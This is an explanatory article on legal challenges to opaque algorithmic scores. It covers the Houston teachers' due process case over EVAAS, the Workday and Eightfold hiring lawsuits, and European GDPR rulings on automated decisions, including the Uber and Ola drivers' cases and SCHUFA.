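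William Sanders, who developed EVAAS, told Education Week (2008) that researchers had duplicated and tested his model in three studies, though he had never shared the algorithms. Even if such studies show that the method is sound in general, a teacher can't use them to check that SAS linked her to the right students and ran the right data through working software, which is what the court meant by an accurate score.

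### Why correcting one score could change the others

The district acknowledged that scores could contain mistakes but told teachers it would not recalculate a score once the analysis was complete. It said that SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the entire district, that the district would have to pay for it again, and that every other teacher's report might change.

A simplified example with four invented teachers shows how this can happen. All four have the same class size and a standard error of 2.5. A teacher's score is the class's average gain minus the group's average. Ben's class had an average gain of 8, but someone entered it as 20.

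| | Gain | Index with the error | Rating | Index after correction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | −2.4 | well below | −1.2 | below |
| Ben | 20, corrected to 8 | 3.2 | well above | −0.4 | no detectable difference |
| Carla | 12 | 0 | no detectable difference | 1.2 | above |
| Dev | 10 | −0.8 | no detectable difference | 0.4 | no detectable difference |

The mistake raises the group average from 9 to 12 and pushes Ana into the lowest category, where she might lose her job. Ben has no reason to complain about his rating, and Ana could check all her own students' results, find them correct, and still have the wrong rating.

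Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. The phrase exaggerates the likely size of the effect. Among 1,000 classes of equal size, Ben's error would raise the average by only 0.012 points. The example can't show the real effect, because EVAAS used a far more complex calculation than a shared average. Smith also cited no case in which one correction had changed a colleague's rating. But a very small change could matter at a boundary. Rothstein noted that −2.01 and −1.99 fell into different categories despite having no meaningful difference.

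The same obstacle arises in hiring when a tool scores applicants against each other. Correcting Marta's misread CV may then move other applicants up or down, including some the employer has already rejected.

### A right to test the evidence

The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment bars states and their public school districts from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, which broadly means a fair procedure. A job counts as property when the employee has a legal right to keep it. Houston's school district could end a permanent contract only for good cause, and teachers on other contracts had a protected property interest in their jobs until their contracts expired.

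The district argued that the teachers had to show an actual loss of this property. Smith replied that a realistic threat of loss was enough, because the teachers wanted an order against the practice, not money.

Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing, where they could have a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present their own evidence. The Houston teachers argued that these rights were of little use against a score that nobody at the hearing could check. They relied on an established rule of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, that an employer must explain the reason for a dismissal in enough detail for the employee to show any error in it.

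Their closest precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine, and the samples were gone by the time they wanted an independent test. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the Fifth Circuit ruled that due process also required a chance to test the samples. Smith held that a teacher likewise needed a chance to test her score. He thought her argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests were routine and widely accepted, while experts still disagreed about value-added scores.

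The district answered that the score was just one factor, which a hearing officer might disregard. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely do so when the district itself used the score to define ineffective teachers. The officer was formally allowed to disagree with the score but had no way to find an error in the calculation. Principals also had a reason to accept the scores, because the district evaluated them on whether it met its goal for removing ineffective teachers. The union also alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom teaching with EVAAS. The district denied this, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the allegation was true, those ratings were not an independent check on the software.

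On trade secrets, the district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its methods. Smith agreed, but added that SAS's secrets could not excuse the district from its constitutional duties. If a public agency bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that employees cannot challenge, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". SAS could keep its code private, and the district would have to find another basis for dismissing people. (European courts deal with trade secrets differently, as a later section explains.)

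### The case for the scores and the claims that failed

SAS and the district had a serious case for value-added scoring. SAS's *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) argues that the models should be complex because simple ones cannot address educators' concerns about using test data. An SAS employee adds in the comments that EVAAS follows individual students over time, so each student serves as his or her own control. Houston ISD compared the system to an iPhone, which people can use without knowing how to build one. That comparison works for a teacher who wants to see which students need help, but not for one who is about to lose her job, because she needs to know whether her own result is wrong.

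The district also argued that the standard errors protected teachers from misclassification and that estimates from three years of data were more stable than estimates from one. Its own evidence on stability was mixed. In another state, about half of the teachers identified as ineffective from three years of data were still ineffective three years later. Some of the others may have improved, but a policy of removing teachers identified this way would have dismissed many who later did better.

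This defence defeated the claim that the scores were irrational. The policy only had to be a rational means to a legitimate purpose, and the court concluded that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district noted that 42 states used some measure of student performance in appraisals, and Rothstein conceded that EVAAS scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. In a similar Tennessee case about bonuses, another federal court had accepted a confidence level of 68%.

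Two other claims failed. The teachers argued that EVAAS was too vague to tell them how to earn a better rating, but Smith found it enough that they knew a low score could lead to dismissal and understood in general terms how the system worked. They also argued that aligning classroom ratings with EVAAS violated equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified differences in treatment, but Smith did not see how alignment sorted teachers into classes.

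The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Smith denied it on the procedural due process claim, so the teachers could take that claim to trial but had not yet won it.

### Settlement after ten years

Education Week (2017) reported in October of that year that the case had settled before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher as long as she could not independently test or challenge her score. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses.

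Under the ban, the district could in principle have resumed value-added dismissals if a vendor let teachers check their scores. The president of the Houston union said the district had no contractor willing or able to do this. After a separate agreement, the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas* confirmed that districts elsewhere in the state could still use value-added measures in appraisals.

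Houston first used the model in 2007, initially to award bonuses, according to an opinion piece in Education Week (2014). The settlement came about ten years later, six years after the scores entered teachers' appraisals and three and a half years after the lawsuit began. By the time the teachers obtained a ruling, the district had already stopped calculating the scores. The lawsuit did not seek damages, so teachers who had left their jobs received none from it.

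### Why private employers are not bound

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts government, so the Houston reasoning applies to public employers but not to a private haulage company. A private-sector employee who wants to challenge a secret score needs a statute or contract that lets her do so, and she may have to sue to get the evidence, as a later section on Workday and Eightfold describes.

Even within the public sector, the reasoning applies only to people with a property interest. The Tennessee court decided that teachers had no such interest in a bonus. An applicant has an even weaker claim, since she has no job to lose. Marta would probably gain nothing from the Houston ruling even if she had applied for a payroll job with the school district.

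The ruling also imposed no duty on SAS, which the teachers had not sued. In *AI Systems as State Actors*, Crawford and Schultz (2019) call the lack of attention to private vendors' accountability a concerning gap, because governments increasingly buy such systems and then say they do not know how the systems work.

No later US decision appears to have applied the Houston reasoning to an employer's scoring software. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the Fifth Circuit never reviewed this one because the parties settled. Earlier federal rulings had upheld value-added appraisals. The union has based its more recent disputes with the district on state law. Its *Original Verified Petition* (2023), for example, relied on teachers' rights under the Texas Education Code to have a say in how the district appraises them.

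Due process arguments have had more success in disputes over public benefits. The AI Now Institute describes early victories by people whose disability or health care benefits an algorithm had cut. In Arkansas, a review of the code and technical documents during litigation showed that the system did not properly account for the needs of patients with cerebral palsy or diabetes. *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) goes further, arguing that a public agency probably violates due process if it adopts an AI system without evaluating it. The first duty to check the system would then fall on the agency rather than the person it scores.

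## Two US lawsuits over vendor scores: Workday and Eightfold

An applicant rejected by a private employer cannot use the constitutional argument that helped the Houston teachers, so she must sue under a statute. Applicants in two California lawsuits are relying on different statutes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, rejected applicants are using anti-discrimination law against the vendor whose software handled their applications. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, two applicants argue that a match score is a consumer report, the legal category that covers credit reports and background checks. If they are right, applicants could see and dispute the information behind their scores. Neither court has decided whether the vendor broke the law.

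### A hundred rejections and no score

Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features and been rejected every time. He claims the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the evidence in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Four other applicants over 40 described hundreds of applications, nearly all unsuccessful. Each also reported at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met.

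None of these accounts includes a match score. In a 2025 brief, Workday told the court that applicants could not determine whether it had denied them a recommendation. They had to infer the software's role from the pattern of results. Mobley pointed to the number and variety of the jobs, one of which he was already doing as a contractor. He also pointed to rejection emails that arrived in the early morning. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours of his application.

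A rejection email sent at two in the morning suggests that nobody was working at the time, but not that AI made the decision. Employers can set Workday's software to reject anyone who gives a certain answer, such as refusing to relocate, and to send the email immediately or later. Workday stressed that this feature involves no AI. It also said that some employers sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group with a mass email. These rejections can all look the same to an applicant, who would need a log of what triggered each email to distinguish them, and only the employer or the vendor could have that log.

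At first Mobley could not identify the product that had assessed him either. According to the law firm Proskauer, his original complaint alleged that Workday's tools let its customers make "discriminatory and subjective judgments". The court dismissed that complaint but let him amend it, and in the new version he blamed the tools themselves. A year later Workday still objected that he had not named a product, and assumed that he meant Workday Recruiting, its applicant tracking system. The amended complaint mentioned a component called Workday Assessment Connector. Workday's lawyers told the judge that this component only links employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence.

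The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the recruiter a label such as "strong" or "low". Spotlight also rates how well an application fits a job, while Fetch searches for past applicants who might suit a current vacancy. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Past applicants whom Fetch doesn't select receive no rejection, so they have no sign that a tool evaluated them.

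Workday denies the allegations. It says that its technology considers only qualifications, not characteristics such as race or age, and that it rigorously tests its products for bias, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

### Whether a vendor can be responsible

Workday's main defence is that its customers decide whom to hire. In its 2025 brief, it compared Workday Recruiting to Microsoft Word, because every customer buys the same product and uses it as they like. Workday said that customers can switch off or ignore the AI features, that every application remains available for a person to read, and that it stresses to customers the importance of human decisions.

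But an available application may still go unread. Workday said some customers might review every application, others might reject applicants in groups, and others might consider only people with a personal recommendation. Only the first practice resembles what the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement.

US anti-discrimination laws apply to employers, their agents, and employment agencies. Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers, but not as an employment agency. Her reason, as the law firm Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, was that customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. She contrasted this with software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way".

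Judge Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a violation. She did not find that Workday had rejected anyone or that it was in fact an agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. To win on age, the plaintiffs must identify the practice, show a significant disparity, and prove that the practice caused it. To prove causation, they need to know which applications the tools scored and what happened to those applications afterwards.

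### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim as a collective. Under the federal age discrimination law, people must opt in to such a case, and they can do so only if their situations are similar enough to be decided together. Courts in California usually check this similarity twice. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the first check a "low bar", because passing it only means that people are notified of the lawsuit. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the vendor can ask the judge to reconsider and break up the collective.

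Workday argued that nobody could belong to the collective, because its software does not recommend candidates. Lin quoted Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and Workday's description of how Candidate Skills Match labels applicants. She added that software can be part of a decision even if it cannot reject anyone automatically.

Workday also argued that employers use the features too differently for one case to cover them all. Lin answered that the central question was whether the system disadvantages people over 40, which is the same question for everyone, however much weight each employer gives the labels. On this view, the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so the plaintiffs did not yet have to show why each employer had rejected each person. This reasoning suits an early stage of the case, but it does not settle what happens if an employer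 never switched the features on, since applicants there all competed on the same terms.

The collective was potentially very large. Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period, according to a Workday filing cited in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure includes all rejections, even those by recruiters who had never used an AI feature.

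In July 2025, Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that used AI features from HiredScore, which it had acquired, so that their applicants could join the lawsuit too (*Order Re Hiredscore Dispute*, 2025; Charap and Houri, 2023, updated December 2025). The order shows that the vendor could supply at least one part of a trace, the names of employers that used a feature. On 2 December 2025, the court approved a plan for notifying applicants, and more than 15,000 people have since joined.

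### The three rulings of 29 May 2026

The plaintiffs next used discovery, when each side can demand relevant material from the other, to ask Workday for its bias-testing material, its customers' applicant data and reports on its own workforce. Magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled on these requests, and three lawyers at the firm Duane Morris describe the order in detail (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

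She began with the bias tests. Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias and claimed attorney-client privilege over the tests. The plaintiffs replied that privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, not underlying facts, and that data scientists had written the testing code. They argued that involving a lawyer does not make technical work privileged, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter on the order from the law firm Houston Harbaugh.

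Beeler agreed that a lawyer's direction alone would not make the material privileged. But Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was to give legal advice, and that no regulator had received it. She relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data, which is not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, which can reveal legal thinking. Workday claimed protection only for the second kind, and Beeler held that the data, testing code and results were all privileged.

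The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because mentioning outside court that tests exist does not waive the privilege. If Workday relied on favourable results in its defence, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger argument for seeing them. For now, the public cannot check the results of the tests Workday advertises.

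The newsletter's description of the plaintiffs as seeking "the guts of its AI program" goes further than the order it quotes. The testing code measures how groups of applicants fare, while the scoring model produces the label for each applicant. The court did not decide in this dispute whether Workday must disclose the scoring model. Even with complete access to the tests, Mobley would not have learned what label he received or whether a recruiter looked at it. The tests might have helped him show a disparity, which is a different part of his case.

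Beeler's second ruling concerned applicants' records. A party to a federal lawsuit must produce material in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its content, in a clause quoted by the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract also allows Workday to hand over a customer's data under a court order, and the plaintiffs argued that this gave Workday control of the data. Beeler held that they had not shown control, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand.

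The plaintiffs won the third dispute. Workday must produce its EEO-1 reports, which are annual federal filings that count its own employees, and documents from its dealings with the agency that monitors federal contractors. Beeler considered them relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so they may show whether it knew of possible disparities. The documents are a limited substitute for the missing data. EEO-1 reports classify employees by job, race and sex but not by age, and they do not include the scores Workday's tools gave to applicants it rejected.

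The plaintiffs had also asked for applicants' names. That request did not go forward because the plaintiffs had already conceded, in demands to other companies, that they did not need the names.

### How the records fall between vendor and employer

Suppose Marta had applied through Workday and joined the lawsuit. She would need to know whether the haulage company had switched on an AI feature, what label the feature gave her, whether anyone opened her application and what triggered the rejection. Workday may be able to answer the first question, as it had to for HiredScore's customers. The other answers are probably in the haulage company's Workday account, and the company owns the contents of that account under the contract.

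Her lawyers could subpoena the haulage company for the records, using a legal order to someone outside the lawsuit. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* subpoenaed employers, but some employers replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. Workday said it did not control the data. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together but did not resolve the problem.

The disputed records concern applicants and may be readable, unlike the secret code in the Houston case. Sharma and Molamohammadi predicted that divided control would make it hard to establish which component caused a discriminatory outcome. *Mobley* adds an obstacle they did not test: the parties can disagree about who has to produce an existing record.

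Employers and applicants both have good reason to want the contract clause, because it keeps a vendor from browsing applicants' files or giving them to any stranger who asks. A narrower clause could still protect them while requiring the vendor to export specified records when an applicant brings a claim. But Mobley could not have negotiated a narrower clause because he was not a party to the contract.

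The privilege ruling may also affect future testing. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests, and Houston Harbaugh calls the order a roadmap for doing so. A company that follows this advice may test more candidly, without fearing that a bad result will become evidence against it, but it also has a reason to keep the results from customers and applicants. Tests that a company runs for ordinary business reasons or for a regulator are harder to protect, so this approach would not protect every test that a law requires.

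The plaintiffs also alleged that Workday had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024. If that is true, no one could recover the data through a better contract or a different ruling on privilege.

### After the order

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the claims under California's anti-discrimination law to continue. Workday had argued that the plaintiffs had not sufficiently connected the alleged wrongdoing to the state. Lin found the connection plausible because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, develops and operates its tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let one plaintiff's amended disability claim proceed but dismissed a race claim that another had added without permission.

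At the hearing a week earlier, she had called Workday's position "odd" and, according to Law360, said it could expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". Her ruling makes it harder for a vendor based in California to avoid the state's law by arguing that its customers are elsewhere. It does not help the plaintiffs get records, because a vendor that runs the software does not necessarily have a right to its customers' data.

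Two days later Lin rejected the plaintiffs' request to overturn Beeler's discovery order, concluding that it was "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". Before ruling, she had told Workday to respond on whether it possessed the customers' data. The plaintiffs have since filed a fourth amended complaint, and Workday has denied all liability.

In September 2026 the Workday plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify classes for their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike a collective, a class can include people who have not opted in. The plaintiffs argued that the case is too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They also argued that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one answer about its effects would settle the question for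 everyone.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and moved to break up the age collective. In its filings, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday uses the difficulty of tracing as a defence. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened her. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 who joined. It also argues that a judge would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday acted as an employer's agent, because recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject.

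The argument has some force. Workday says that most of its customers never used Candidate Skills Match, so many applicants rejected through its software may never have received a match label. Workday also says that applicants' declarations named 112 employers that had enabled one of the three features and nearly 500 that had not. AI could therefore have played a part at about 18% of these employers, so an applicant who blamed Workday's AI for any particular rejection would usually have been wrong.

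Yet people in the collective typically applied for many jobs. If someone applied to ten of those employers, chosen at random, the chance that at least one had enabled a feature would be

1 − (500/612)¹⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. The real figure depends on which employers people chose and on whether the feature was on for that job at that time. So the lack of evidence that the tools scored a given person is compatible with a high probability that they did. The law may still require her to prove it.

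Workday also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence about bias, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the feature. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert could not do this because the data from discovery contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Employers' records might not have filled the gap completely, because many employers avoid asking for a date of birth.

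Lin has not ruled on these arguments from Workday. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective as Workday asks, the people who joined could still sue individually, but each would have to trace their own applications.

### A match score as a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they claim that Eightfold scored them without following the rules for consumer reports. They do not have to prove discrimination to win on this claim.

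Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal and did not get an interview for either. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a programme manager job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. The web address for Kistler's applications included "eightfold.ai/careers", and Bhaumik had to sign in with an email account that linked to a website controlled by Eightfold. Neither has seen a score. The complaint makes its claim that Eightfold scored, ranked or graded them "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client lacks direct knowledge.

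According to the complaint, Eightfold's Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The complaint cites a blog post by an Eightfold engineer to describe how the software produces the score in three stages. The software first converts the CV and the job description into embeddings, the vectors described in the first section. It then calculates features such as overlap in skills, progression between job titles, and similarity to people who have done well in the job. Finally, it combines these features into a prediction, using a model trained on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings whose outcomes Eightfold knew.

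Some of these features go beyond what the applicant wrote. The complaint alleges that the software estimates her future job titles and how likely she is to join a company like the employer. According to the complaint, Eightfold's privacy policy covers inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes" and lists professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and similar sites. The complaint alleges only on information and belief that Eightfold used the two women's location data, internet activity and cookies.

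The Fair Credit Reporting Act dates from 1970, when US legislators worried about firms that sold files on people's debts, habits and morals. It defines a consumer report broadly, as one that communicates information about a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and that a business uses, or expects to use, to decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance or employment. The report must also come from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to provide such reports to others.

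The plaintiffs argue that a match score fits every part of this definition because Eightfold collects and evaluates information on applicants, charges employers for the result, and expects them to use it in hiring. They cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which said that a firm could count as a consumer reporting agency if it generated scores for an employer using data from sources other than that employer. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, so a court may find its reasoning persuasive but need not follow it.

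### What applicants could then see and dispute

If the Act applies, an employer would have to tell an applicant, in a separate document, that it planned to obtain a report on her, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to give her a copy and a description of her rights. She could ask the vendor for the information it held on her and its sources. If she disputed any of it, the vendor would have to investigate, correct any error and notify the employer. The vendor would also need reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports.

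For Marta, the most useful right would be to see a copy before the rejection. She could then discover, while the vacancy was still open, that the software had misdated her payroll job. The applicants in *Mobley*, by contrast, are trying to obtain records years later. But this right would slow hiring considerably, because an employer with 10,000 applicants would have to send thousands of copies and wait for replies before rejecting those people based on their scores.

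The rights would work better for facts than for predictions. "Six years in payroll" is either true or false, but a Match Score of 2.5 estimates how well someone fits a job, and it is unclear what would make that estimate inaccurate. The Act also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the general right to see one's file, and Eightfold could cite this exemption if an applicant asked for her score. A copy of the report sent before a rejection might still include the score. Neither a file request nor the pre-rejection copy clearly entitles her to the weights or the model, so she could correct an input without learning how much it affected her score.

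Kistler and Bhaumik's claims are narrower than this list of rights. They mainly allege that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting written assurances from employers that they would follow the rules. To prove this, they would mainly need Eightfold's contracts and procedures, not an explanation of why PayPal turned Kistler down, though they would still have to show that the software evaluated them. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. A similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000, except in class actions. With a million class members, the federal minimum of $100 would add up to $100 million, so such a lawsuit could put pressure on a vendor even if no applicant proved that she had lost a job.

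### Eightfold's answer

Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants themselves provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by mid-November 2026.

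The TechTarget opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* sides with Eightfold. It argues that a company does not become a reporting agency by selling a database in which customers store personal data, and that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to regulate AI vendors this way. It also proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the applicant's information.

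The case probably depends on whether Eightfold is more like a supplier of tools or a credit bureau. A vendor whose software only compares the CVs an employer receives with the job description looks like a supplier of tools, but one that adds information from elsewhere and reuses one employer's applicant data to assess people for another looks more like a credit bureau. The complaint alleges that Eightfold both adds outside information and reuses applicant data, relying largely on the company's marketing and privacy policy. Those documents describe what the product can do, which may differ from what it did with Kistler's application to PayPal.

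Eightfold also describes its score as a match between a candidate and one job, not a stand-alone score for the person. This could help Eightfold argue that the score does not report on anyone's "personal characteristics". The plaintiffs can reply that predicting whether someone will succeed in a job requires judgments about that person.

A win for the Eightfold plaintiffs would not automatically cover every vendor. Workday told the court in *Mobley* that it does not share one customer's applicant data with other customers. If that is accurate, the theory against Eightfold would fit a tool that uses only the employer's own records less well than one that draws on a pool of outside data, as Eightfold's allegedly does. Applicants screened by such an employer-only tool would need another source for a right to an explanation, such as the state laws covered in a later section.

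## European rulings on automated decisions and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, entitles people to information about automated decisions. An applicant who wants to know why software rejected her does not have to prove discrimination or convince a court that a match score is a kind of credit report. The main rulings concern drivers and consumers, not job applicants. But the companies in those cases argued, much as hiring vendors and employers do, that a person had made the decision, that their customers had made it, or that the method was a trade secret.

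### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. As in the old UK rules, the exceptions are contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

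Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers. If an employer can show that a person made the decision, it may therefore have to give the applicant a copy of her data, including her score, but not explain how the tool calculated it. That gives companies a reason to argue that their staff made the decision, as most employers in the ICO's study did.

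### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Most of the drivers belonged to a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), and one worked in Portugal, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that organised the lawsuits. Both companies ran their own systems, so the drivers did not have to go through an outside vendor to get the records.

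One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that only one of the four received any details of the allegation against him, and that Uber called the decisions final. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the drivers lost significant income and that there was no personal contact.

The other two cases were about everyday management. According to a second WageIndicator summary, drivers asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. WageIndicator reports that they asked Ola for information on how it allocated journeys, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

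Uber defended its handling of the fraud cases by telling the BBC that it deactivated accounts only after a specialist team had reviewed them manually, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister worked for the drivers, reported in 2021 that the lower court had accepted this review as meaningful human intervention. The appeal judges disagreed and described the human role as little more than a "purely symbolic act", according to the trade news site TaxiPoint.

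The ruling against Uber goes further than the ICO's example of a manager who glances at the red applications before rejecting them. Uber lost even though it said its team had reviewed each account. A reviewer who never hears from the driver can confirm that the data match the fraud rule, but may not learn that he had a good reason for his cancellations. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about the same company's review process. An employer therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers examined and could change, because it can't rely on the review stage alone.

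The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told TaxiPoint that the court had classed several processes as automated decisions under Article 22, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and producing fraud scores. The companies had to disclose the personal data and profiling behind the fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court rejected their argument that this would weaken their security and expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. (The title is wrong, because the judgments concerned access to data, not employment status.) Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency, says companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision.

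The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had again cited trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

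The court did accept Uber's explanation to one driver as clear and sufficient for the time being. Uber told him that an automated rule had used his completed rides, the cancelled rides for which he had received a fee, and the ratio between the two. The rule had flagged possible fraud because he had collected cancellation fees on a disproportionate number of rides in a short period. With that explanation, a driver can check the numbers against his own records or explain why passengers cancelled so often.

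### When the score itself is the decision

An employer that buys scores from a vendor may be unable to explain them, and the vendor can say that it doesn't make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in lending in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The agency estimates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to businesses.

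A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

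The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA's software did automatically from personal data. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. The Court concluded that when a bank "draws strongly" on a score and the score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

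The Court of Justice ruled this way mainly because loan applicants might otherwise get no explanation from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. The applicants in *Mobley* faced a similar problem when Workday and its customers each told them to get the records from the other. For credit scores, the Court solved this problem by requiring an explanation from the company that calculated the score, because that company knows how it did so.

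The Court of Justice also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that companies must respect even if nobody complains. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of the article's exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

### Applying the test to a match score

The Court has not ruled on a hiring score, so this example applies its reasoning to a new case. Suppose Marta applies for the payroll job in Germany. The scoring vendor gives her a 68, and the haulage company's software rejects everyone below 70 without anyone opening their applications.

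Marta's case appears to meet all three conditions. The vendor's software evaluates her automatically, and missing an interview is a significant effect of the kind the preamble mentions. The haulage company also relies on the score more heavily than the banks did, because a score below 70 always leads to rejection. On this reading, the vendor made an automated decision about Marta by producing her score of 68, and she could ask the vendor to explain it.

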